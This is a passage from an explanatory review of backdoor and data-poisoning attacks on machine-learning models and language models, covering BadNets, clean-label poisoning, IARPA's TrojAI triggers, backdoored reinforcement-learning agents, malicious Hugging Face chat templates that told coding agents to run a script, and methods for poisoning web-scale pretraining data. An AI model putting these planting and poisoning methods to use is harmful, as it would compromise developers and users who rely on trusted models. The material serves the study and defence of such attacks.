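# Backdoor attacks on machine learning models and the DARPA and IARPA programmes against them

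## What a backdoor in a trained model is and who could plant one

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately put there and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. The rest of the time the model works as its users expect. The standard early case is a reader of traffic signs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained an image classifier to sort photographs of American road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. It read ordinary signs about as well as an honestly trained classifier did. When a yellow square the size of a Post-it note appeared at the bottom of a stop sign, it reported a speed-limit sign about nine times in ten. The three researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the classifier called it a speed-limit sign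 with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

### Why ordinary tests miss it

An image classifier is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by running examples through the model, comparing each output with the example's label (the correct answer, such as "stop sign") and shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, which engineers can't read the way a programmer reads code. Because training from scratch is expensive, many people take a finished model and train it a little further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from text in much the same way.

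Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor through the training examples. They added copies of stop-sign photographs with the sticker pasted on and the label changed to "speed limit", and the training algorithm learned this pattern like any other. The yellow square is the trigger, and the answer "speed limit" is the target behaviour, which is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour, was 90.3% for the yellow square. Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the classifier without the backdoor. The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, a poison rate of 10% was enough to plant a backdoor.

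Someone who receives a model normally tests it on held-back labelled examples, called the validation set, and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some threshold. Gu and colleagues define the attacker's task by two conditions. The backdoored model must reach that threshold on the validation set, and it must give the attacker's chosen answer, which differs from an honest model's, whenever the input contains the trigger. A validation set of ordinary photographs contains no triggers, so a model can score well on it however it responds to the trigger. In one version of the digit experiment, the backdoored model made slightly fewer errors on clean images than the honest one, 0.48% against 0.50%.

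For this to work, the trigger must not appear in the test data or in everyday use. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes triggers as rare, since a common one would disturb the model's usual functions and raise suspicion. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community, calls backdoors "trojans". The trigger can also be an everyday object that is present only when the attacker wants it to be. In IARPA's example, a classifier tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but an attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

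The backdoor in the traffic-sign experiment was well hidden, but not perfectly. With a small picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Someone who checked each class separately against a model without the backdoor would have noticed, but people who outsource training usually have no such model.

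### Four things that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model trained without tampering gets it wrong. The attacker searches for the alteration after training and can exploit only weaknesses the model already has. A backdoor is a weakness that the attacker trains into the model and activates with a trigger of their choice. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI* distinguishes "test-time" from "training-time" attacks, and reports that one of the laboratory's researchers needed only hours to train a backdoor into a popular vision network, which then classified people wearing the trigger as teddy bears.

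Backdoors and adversarial examples have different origins, but the distinction is much less clear in practice. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of IARPA's research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) concede that the two look very similar from outside, and that a patch on an image that causes a strong misclassification could be either. Their test teams tried to train models to resist adversarial examples so that detectors would not confuse the two, but still had trouble with false alarms throughout the programme.

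Prompt injection attacks a language model through its input, which contains an instruction that the model follows. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on AI coding assistants, called the "Rules File Backdoor", in which invisible characters conceal instructions inside a shared configuration file. Despite its name, the attack leaves the assistant's weights unchanged and can work on a model that has no backdoor. Inspecting the model would therefore not reveal the attack, and defenders would need to inspect the file.

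Some poisoning of training data merely makes a model worse. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work by Shen and colleagues, in which an attacker who poisoned 10% of the training data caused a model to misclassify one class of input 99% of the time. A failure this large is easy to catch because the errors show up on ordinary validation data.

Finally, a model download can contain ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates a model into its weights and the code that runs them. Tampering with the code is an old problem. The file contains a malicious program, which may start as soon as somebody loads the model, and malware scanners are the first line of defence. A backdoor in the weights contains no program for a scanner to find. The model has learned to respond differently when a trigger is present, but it computes its answers by the same process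 either way.

Language models have blurred this last boundary. People who run them on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, which contain both the weights and a "chat template", a short script that formats every message before the model receives it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) shows that an attacker can put the trigger condition in this script without changing the weights. The researchers uploaded several such models to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and recorded that a security scan of one had finished without warnings. They then removed all the models. To the user this behaves like a backdoor, but the template is readable text, so anyone who opens it can check it far more easily than the weights.

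### Who is in a position to plant one

An attacker's role in building the model affects both what they can do and what the defender can still examine.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can change | What the defender can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor of training data | Some of the examples, sometimes their labels | The full training set, the training code, the weights |
| Outsourced trainer | Training data, training settings, the weights directly | The returned weights, and their results on the client's own test data |
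| Publisher of a pretrained model | Training data, settings, weights, architecture, accompanying files | The downloaded files and the model's responses, but rarely the training data |
| Insider at the developer | Whatever their access covers, which may include data, code and weights | In principle everything, including records of who changed what |

Someone who contributes training data has the least power of any attacker but the easiest way in. Reese and colleagues recount a 2023 conference talk in which the security researcher Will Pearce pointed out that large public datasets are often spread across many web domains, some of which expire and go up for sale. Whoever buys one can replace its content, and developers who still trust the address will download it. The developer then has all the evidence, including the poisoned example, but a dataset scraped from the web is too large for anyone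 to check every item. Even a company that trains its model entirely in-house is open to this attack.

An outsourced trainer can alter the data and the training settings, or set the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues assume only two limits on the trainer: the client sets the architecture (the number and arrangement of the model's layers), and the trainer never sees the client's validation set. The traffic-sign results show that neither limit protected the client much.

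An attacker who publishes pretrained models reaches more victims but can't control what they do with the model after downloading it, and many will fine-tune it. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. They took an American sign classifier trained to misread any sign with the sticker and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish classifier scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the American trigger. A network without the backdoor scored 70.2% on the same triggered images, so part of the backdoor had survived. The researchers then multiplied the weights that fed the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, which reduced accuracy on triggered images to 45.1% but also lowered clean accuracy to 68.3%. The paper's often-quoted 25% drop refers to this strengthened version.

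Later backdoors can stay inactive until a user adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports on BadBone, a backdoor in a published vision model that is activated by "prompt learning", a form of customisation that takes little compute. In one test before adaptation, the trigger succeeded on 0.10% of images, the same as for a clean model. On standard tests after adaptation, it succeeded on nearly 99%. Scanning the downloaded model only before customising it is therefore too early to catch the backdoor.

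An attacker doesn't need much money to make and publish a backdoored model. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear fine-tuned a freely downloadable language model until it reliably wrote code with an exploitable flaw. She needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and under $100.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can examine them, but typically lacks the training data and a clean original for comparison. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that a downloader can only send the model inputs and read its responses, which is somewhat too pessimistic. Even the simplest check, that the file is the one the publisher released, has not been done reliably. When Gu and colleagues surveyed the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of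 pretrained models, they found 22 entries with no checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does). One well-used model had a checksum that did not match the download, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected an innocent oversight.

Insiders can skip all of this because they already have legitimate access. The documented cases that Reese and colleagues collect are mostly thefts of code and trade secrets. The exception is the case of an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. Little about that incident is public. An intruder can also gain an insider's level of access. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's and Hugging Face's hosting platforms that gave them access to customers' private models.

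### Attacks outside the laboratory

Backdoors are easy to plant in experiments, but there is very little evidence that anyone has used one in a real attack. Reese and colleagues write that most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. One demonstration, PoisonGPT, offered a tampered language model under a name that users could mistake for that of a legitimate model. The programme also ran its own detection methods on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. According to the report, hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild".

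This is some evidence, but a search that finds nothing is only as reliable as its detectors. The same report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's large language models, so the result is better evidence about small image classifiers than about chatbots.

The best-documented incidents since that report appeared in January 2026 are of other kinds. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) exposed a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and had over 200,000 downloads. The repository included a loader program that fetched password-stealing software, and the model was only bait. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's library, has flagged about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, out of more than four million. These are scanner alerts about files, not confirmed attacks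 or confirmed backdoors in weights.

The closest case came in November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. Two had a Windows remote-access program appended after the weights and an altered chat template that made the model begin its replies with the command to unpack it. The other three had a real trigger. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), their templates told AI coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". So someone has now publicly distributed language models with a hidden, triggered behaviour, but the behaviour was in the template, and no part of the attack depended on learned weights. The trigger was also a very common phrase rather than a rare one.

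The "victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, not infected computers. Copies of the first two models downloaded before 26 November, the day before he published, contained the payload but not the template change that launches it. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Ollama, another distributor of models, still offered an identical copy of one file.

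DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese language model, is harder to classify. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested it on 50 programming tasks. When the instructions contained no political reference, 19% of the model's code had security flaws. When they said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. The Tibet figure comes from 250 responses to one of the 121 wordings that CrowdStrike tried, and another language model graded the responses. Still, CrowdStrike found statistically significant effects for several politically sensitive terms that were irrelevant to the tasks.

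CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training gave certain names negative associations that also affected the model's code. If so, the behaviour is closer to what researchers call a natural trojan, a trigger-like weakness that a model picks up in ordinary training. It would not be a backdoor, because nobody intended it. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, and the model's responses alone are not enough, since a deliberate backdoor with a low attack success rate could produce the same figures.

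## Planting a backdoor through poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons training data changes some of the examples and relies on the ordinary training algorithm to plant the backdoor. In their handwritten-digit experiment, Gu and colleagues copied a random share of the training images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies new labels. They had checked that this corner was dark in every original image, so none of the originals contained the trigger. They then retrained the network on the originals and copies together. In some runs they also had to adjust the training settings to get the training error to settle, which an outsourced trainer can do but someone who only contributes data can't.

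BadNets tested all 90 ways of making a network mislabel one digit as another. On clean images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and at most 0.09% of images with the trigger did not get the attacker's label. In a harder version, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one up, so the network had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. This attack worked on more than 99% of images with the trigger.

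### Why training keeps the accuracy and learns the trigger

A training algorithm searches for weights that make the average loss small. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output for one example is from that example's label. If an attacker adds *n* triggered examples to *N* clean ones, the average splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; p\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big), \qquad p=\frac{n}{N+n}$$

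Here *θ* stands for the weights, *f* for the model, *ℓ* for the loss on one example, *T(x)* for the input *x* with the trigger added, and *p* for the poison rate. The left part is the average loss on clean examples with their true labels *y*. The right part is the average loss on triggered examples, measured against the attacker's label. The formula groups the terms this way, but the training algorithm just adds up the loss over the whole training set.

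The left part is what an honest trainer would minimise, and at a low poison rate it has nearly all of the weight. Any change that made the model misclassify ordinary images would therefore raise the total, so the model stays accurate on clean images. The right part becomes small only if the model gives the attacker's label to triggered inputs. Because the two parts concern different inputs, a large network can make both small at once, though reducing one can slightly increase the other. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of triggered digits, errors on clean images went up and errors on triggered images went down.

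A term multiplied by a tiny *p* can still change what a model learns. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 57 doctored photographs to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, a poison rate of about 0.0095%. Each doctored photograph showed a face with purple sunglasses pasted on and was labelled as the same target person, regardless of whose face it was. After training, the model identified about 90% of faces with the sunglasses as the target person, counting only answers that it gave with a probability above 85%. Clean accuracy was between 97.5% and 98.0%, against 97.83% for a model trained without the poison. The attacker knew neither the model's architecture nor the rest of the training set.

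A calculation with invented probabilities helps explain the result. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gives to the label. If the model ignores the sunglasses and gives the target person a probability of 0.001, each poisoned photograph has a loss of 6.9. A clean photograph that the model identifies with a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01. The 57 poisoned photographs therefore add as much to the total loss as about 39,000 well-learned clean ones. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) that training in general adjusts the weights most for the examples that the model gets wrong. The model can reduce the loss on all 57 photographs by learning a single rule about purple sunglasses, without memorising each one as an exception.

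(The true weight of the poison in this experiment is a little uncertain. To balance the training, Chen and colleagues drew 90 images of each person in every pass through the data, so the weight depended on how many honest photographs the target person had.)

The success rate depended on the trigger. When the researchers made the glasses in the training images barely noticeable, 57 images gave a success rate above 90% with purple sunglasses but only 7.25% with large black-framed glasses. The researchers suspect that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face. Real glasses were also less reliable than pasted ones. Five volunteers wore a pair of black sunglasses, and the researchers tested each volunteer on a model whose poisoned images included photographs of the other four. With 40 poisoned images, the model identified two of the volunteers as the target person in every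 photograph. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

Anyone who checks the training data can spot and remove a photograph labelled with the wrong person's name. Clean-label poisoning avoids this risk because every altered example still has a correct label.

Adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class usually fails to plant a backdoor. Turner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as birds, dogs and aeroplanes. Their trigger was a black-and-white pattern in one corner of the image. Even when a quarter of the target class carried the pattern, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. A picture of a bird labelled "bird" has a low loss whether or not the model uses the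 pattern, so training does little to make the model rely on it.

Turner and colleagues therefore altered the pictures slightly before adding the trigger, to make the birds harder for a model to recognise. One method used an image-generating network to shift the pictures towards another class. The other used small pixel changes, as in adversarial examples, calculated on a separate model. People could still see that the pictures showed birds, but the birds' usual features now predicted the label poorly, so the model in training could learn the pattern in the corner more easily.

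With 75 images altered by the second method, 0.15% of the training set, the attack success rate exceeded 50% on half of the classes. Without the alteration, the attack had no effect with fewer than 300 images. Keeping the labels correct still made the attack less effective, since the label-changing attack of Gu and colleagues was already very effective on the same data with about 75 images. Clean accuracy did not visibly change in either case.

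Measurements during training support the explanation. The model's loss on the poisoned pictures was low with the trigger present and high when the researchers removed it, so the model was not classifying the pictures by what they showed. In the most extreme run, the researchers altered every picture of the target class. The finished model misclassified all clean pictures of that class because it had learned to recognise the class only by the trigger.

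Random noise was a poor substitute for these alterations. A little noise made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker. Turner and colleagues suggest that heavy noise leaves hardly any features in the picture, so the model learns to use the trigger only when other features are missing. In an ordinary photograph, the other features outweigh the trigger.

An attacker can also use a faint trigger in the training data and a bold one against the trained model. Training programs routinely crop and flip images at random, which made a trigger in a single corner nearly useless. Turner and colleagues therefore repeated a faint pattern in all four corners. Attacks of this kind needed at least 300 images. Whenever the faint pattern succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the full-contrast version succeeded on nearly all of them.

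A later attack by Saha and colleagues poisons the training data without wrong labels or visible trigger patches that someone looking through it could find. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the attack slightly modifies ordinary pictures of the target class until the network's internal representations of them are similar to those of pictures with the trigger.

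A poisoning attack that uses correctly labelled data is not necessarily a backdoor. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on one particular test image, which the attacker chooses beforehand and never alters. The attack needs no trigger and gives the attacker no control over other inputs. In an experiment on telling dogs from fish, the researchers took each of 1,099 test images in turn and modified one training picture from the other class so that the network's internal representations of the two nearly matched. They then retrained only the network's last layer, and the model misclassified the chosen image every time.

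Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that this perfect score is partly due to their set-up. The last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so the model could fit any example exactly. When they retrained all the layers of a different network, the attack used 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

### The classes of trigger in TrojAI

TrojAI, the IARPA programme on backdoors, needed many backdoored models to test detectors, and its test team varied the triggers to make detection harder. Reese and colleagues describe early training images that showed a traffic sign in front of a street scene, with a coloured polygon on the sign or in the background as the trigger. The table covers these image triggers and one class of trigger from language models.

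| Class of trigger | Condition for it to work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | None: it works on inputs of every class | A polygon turns any sign into the target class |
| Class-conditional | The input belongs to a chosen source class | A polygon turns class 2 into class 3 and has no effect on class 5 |
| Spatial | The trigger is in a particular place | A polygon works only at the bottom left of the sign |
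| Spectral | The trigger has a particular colour | A red polygon works, and the same polygon in blue does not |
| Whole-image filter | A colour change covers the entire picture | A sepia tone |
| Semantic | The input has a particular meaning, in whatever words | Any text about computer science |

One model can contain several triggers. TrojAI's image models had up to four each, and some had two for the same source class. For example, a red polygon made the model label class 2 images as class 3, and a blue one made it label them as class 4. The test team called the whole-image filters "Instagram triggers". These are hard to find with a method that searches for a small patch, because they change the whole image.

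"Semantic" can describe either a backdoor's target behaviour or its trigger. Reese and colleagues use it for the target behaviour in their account of TrojAI's language models. The trigger was a fixed word or phrase, and the model responded to it by answering the user's question correctly and then moving on to an advertisement for a made-up product. It wrote new advertisements to suit the question, not just ones from its training data. The computer-science trigger in the table is itself semantic, and comes from work by Grimes and colleagues, who edited a model's weights instead of poisoning its data.

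Class-conditional triggers need some extra training examples. Suppose every training image with a polygon shows a class 2 sign and is labelled "class 3". The model can fit these images by learning the attacker's intended rule, that a class 2 sign with a polygon counts as class 3. But the simpler rule that any polygon means class 3 fits them equally well, and a model that learned it would also misclassify signs of other classes when they had a polygon. TrojAI's test team therefore also placed triggers on images of other classes and kept their correct labels. The simpler rule produces errors on these images, so only the conditional rule gives a low loss. A model can learn a condition on the polygon's position or colour in the same way, from correctly labelled images with the polygon in the wrong place or colour.

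### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels every box, whereas an image classifier gives one label to the whole picture, so an attacker has more to alter in a detector's training data. TrojAI's triggers could delete a box, add one where there was no object, move one, or change its class. In one example from a public collection of everyday photographs, the model draws a box around every zebra in a herd except the one with a patch on it.

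Some of these triggers affected only the object that carried them. Others affected every object of a class in the image and could be in the background. In one real street scene, the test team put the trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could be mistaken for public art. The team also gave the polygons textures, which made them harder for a detection method to reconstruct.

Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign model was an object detector trained on 8,612 images, although their attack changed only the class the model assigned to a sign. They used the bounding boxes in the training data to scale the sticker to each sign, but had no information about the sign's angle.

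The two networks in their study also seem to have learned their triggers differently. In the digit network, the trigger was always in the same corner, and some first-layer filters, which detect small patterns across the image, responded specifically to it. Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. The researchers believe the network learned to recognise the sticker in stages, over several layers, because the sticker's size and angle varied.

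### Agents that learn from rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent learns from numerical rewards instead of labelled examples. It acts in an environment, such as a game, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward it receives for the results. An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing the reward whenever the trigger is present.

*TrojDRL* (2019) planted a backdoor in agents trained to play Atari games. The attacker intercepts what the game sends to the agent and adds a grey square to the corner of some frames. In those frames, the agent receives a reward of 1 for the action the attacker wants and −1 for any other. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training frames, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agent play differently when the square appeared.

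A backdoor can also make an agent try to lose a game. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes the programme's tool for making backdoored models and includes a boxing example in which the reward is multiplied by −1 when the trigger is present, so the agent does best by losing. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), Ashcraft and Karra trained two such agents on eight clean copies of the game and two poisoned ones in parallel. Both agents averaged a score of 52 in clean games, but −66 and −60 when the trigger was present.

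Much of TrojAI's own work on agents used LavaWorld, a simple game on a grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach a green goal square in the bottom right. Stepping on a lava square kills it, and it can see only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. Its reward in state *s* at step *t*, out of at most *T* steps, is

$$R(s_t)=\begin{cases}1-0.9\,\dfrac{t}{T} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is the goal}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

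An agent that reaches the goal halfway through the allowed time earns 0.55, a faster one earns more, and one that dies in the lava earns nothing. In poisoned episodes, Reese and colleagues explain, the agent earns a positive reward for entering lava, which also shrinks with time. (The formula that they print for the altered reward leaves lava at zero. That fits neither their explanation nor the behaviour of the trained agents, which walked into lava when the trigger was present.)

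The agent trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned episodes. As with the weighted loss, it does best overall by pursuing the normal goal when there is no trigger and the attacker's goal when there is one. TrojAI's test team found that the best mixture varied by backdoor. Ashcraft and Karra often succeeded with 10% to 20% triggered data, a far larger share than in *TrojDRL*.

In basic LavaWorld, the test team created the trigger by multiplying the numbers that describe the agent's view by one constant and adding another. To use such a trigger on a deployed machine, an attacker would have to tamper with the signal between its sensors and its network. The team considered this unrealistic, so it built a second version of the game, Randomized LavaWorld, in which the lava squares are placed at random. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, which occasionally forms by chance. Once the agent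 has a cross in view, the altered reward applies until the end of the episode, and only the lava squares of the cross earn anything. An ordinary game can produce all these views, so the attacker needs to change only the reward. The team could also generate games that were certain to contain a cross, because getting enough of them by chance would have taken too long.

Ashcraft and Karra had tested a similar trigger in an earlier game, where three extra lava squares could form a cross or a T with a river of lava. Their agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern, and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes with it. They expect such triggers to be harder to detect because detection methods tend to look for unusual inputs, but they did not test this.

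In a more realistic simulation, TrojAI's agent was a small wheeled vehicle. The trigger was other objects flanking or following it in a set formation, which made it drive at the obstacle it normally avoided. The test team also looked for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that hides unwanted behaviour until its overseers can no longer stop it. No agent developed one through ordinary training in simple games whose rewards favoured it, but the team easily planted the same behaviour with poisoned data.

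### Malware classifiers

A backdoor in a program that sorts files into harmless and malicious would let an attacker pass off a malicious file as harmless by putting the trigger in it. Attackers face two restrictions here that are much weaker for photographs. A careless change can leave a program or document unusable, while an altered photograph is still a photograph. The attacker also often cannot choose the labels. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, point out that security companies often gather their training files from crowdsourced feeds. An attacker can submit files to these feeds, but someone else decides which ones are malicious.

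TrojAI's test team met both restrictions when it built backdoored classifiers for PDF files. These were small networks that received 135 numbers about each file, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects. The training data contained 9,000 harmless files and 10,982 malicious ones. The trigger was a combination of values for 3 to 30 of these numbers, chosen from those that most affected a clean classifier's output. The team put the trigger only into harmless files and left their labels unchanged. It then discarded any altered set of numbers that did not correspond to a valid PDF.

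This is clean-label poisoning, but it did not involve making the harmless files harder to recognise, a step that Turner and colleagues needed for photographs. The choice of trigger probably explains the difference. The PDF trigger consists of features that a classifier trained on clean data already uses, while a pattern in the corner of a photograph is irrelevant to such a classifier.

The parts that the test team could alter depended on the type of data. For Android apps, the team altered only the hardware components and permissions listed in the manifest, the file that declares what an app needs from the phone. For network traffic, it altered only the content of the data packets, not their headers, so that the packets remained valid. For Windows programs, it added a new section of bytes to the file, and the backdoor was meant to make the model misidentify the tool that had compressed the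 malware.

Severi and colleagues built a tool that marks Windows programs without breaking them, and used similar methods for PDF files and Android apps. Their attacks worked against several types of classifier. The defences they tried did not stop the attacks completely, and were least effective when the poisoned files resembled the legitimate ones.

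## How much poisoned data a language model needs

Large language models train on so much text that even a low poison rate can require a lot of poisoned data. To poison 0.1% of a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), an attacker has to supply a billion. Earlier researchers stated the amount an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more data. In 2025, an experiment with 250 poisoned documents cast doubt on this.

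### What poisoned text looks like at each stage

Developers train a chatbot in stages, each on a different kind of text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in documents that come mostly from the web. These documents have no labels, so an attacker poisons one by following the trigger with the kind of text they want the model to produce. To make a model write gibberish, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then added a trigger keyword and several hundred random tokens. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, needed the backdoor to work in a finished chatbot, so they wrote their poisoned documents as chats between a user and an assistant.

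The developer next fine-tunes the model on requests paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. A poisoned example pairs a request containing the trigger with an answer the attacker wants. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the request was a harmful question followed by the trigger, and the answer complied with the request. The training set also contained an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, so the model learned to comply with harmful questions only when the trigger was present.

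Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same request, with a record of which one a person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the poisoned pairs that *PoisonBench* (2024) describes, the preferred answer has some feature that the developer never meant to reward. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), the attacker poisons the reward model's training data to create a single trigger that makes the chatbot comply with any harmful request.

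Pretraining data is the easiest for an outsider to poison, because much of it is scraped from the web, where anyone can publish a page. Developers usually select and check the data for later training stages much more carefully, although they often buy it from outside contractors.

### How outsiders can reach the data

Most research on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could get examples into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed two ways to do this. One is to buy expired web domains, the method that Will Pearce, a member of the team, described in his 2023 talk. It works on datasets that list the web addresses and captions of images instead of containing the images.

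At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images, for $60 a year. That is roughly 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because its creators had spent nearly a year collecting it, and enough domains had expired in that time for a buyer with $1,000 to control 0.1% of the images.

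Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged who requested the missing images. Their server returned only a "not found" error, but over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. This targeted poisoning, which used no trigger, made the model misclassify the image they had chosen in 60% of cases.

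The other method poisons text datasets through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, not the live site. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article. If a malicious edit is live at that moment, it stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site. Zhang and colleagues cite the team's conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the open dataset they used for their own models, so they put the attacker's possible share of the whole dataset at up to 0.27%.

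Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison them, and found none. They told Wikipedia and the datasets' maintainers about the weaknesses before publishing.

### Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data

Zhang and colleagues tested what an attacker could do by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data, less than half the share they thought an attacker could poison through Wikipedia alone. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each on 100 billion tokens, of which 100 million were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots using clean instruction and preference data.

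Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. With the gibberish backdoor, up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger produced gibberish, while output without the trigger looked the same as a clean model's. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain a company's private instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten attack on clean models did. The third attack made models favour a particular product or a false fact. It needed no trigger, so it affected every user who asked about the subject.

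The jailbreaking backdoor, which was meant to make the chatbot comply with harmful requests, was the attack that did not survive. The trigger changed the poisoned models' output, often into incoherent text, but they gave no more unsafe answers than clean models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to learn such a complicated pattern. In the earlier *Sleeper Agents* experiments, backdoors planted through fine-tuning did survive safety training.

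The researchers then reduced the amount of poisoned data for the gibberish backdoor by a factor of ten at a time. The backdoor still clearly worked at 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. The researchers trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage was always the same number of tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

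### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

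Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random settings, for a total of 72 models.

The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the target behaviour was gibberish. The team measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the inverse of the probability that a language model gives to a typical token in a text. Random tokens therefore have a much higher perplexity than fluent text. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

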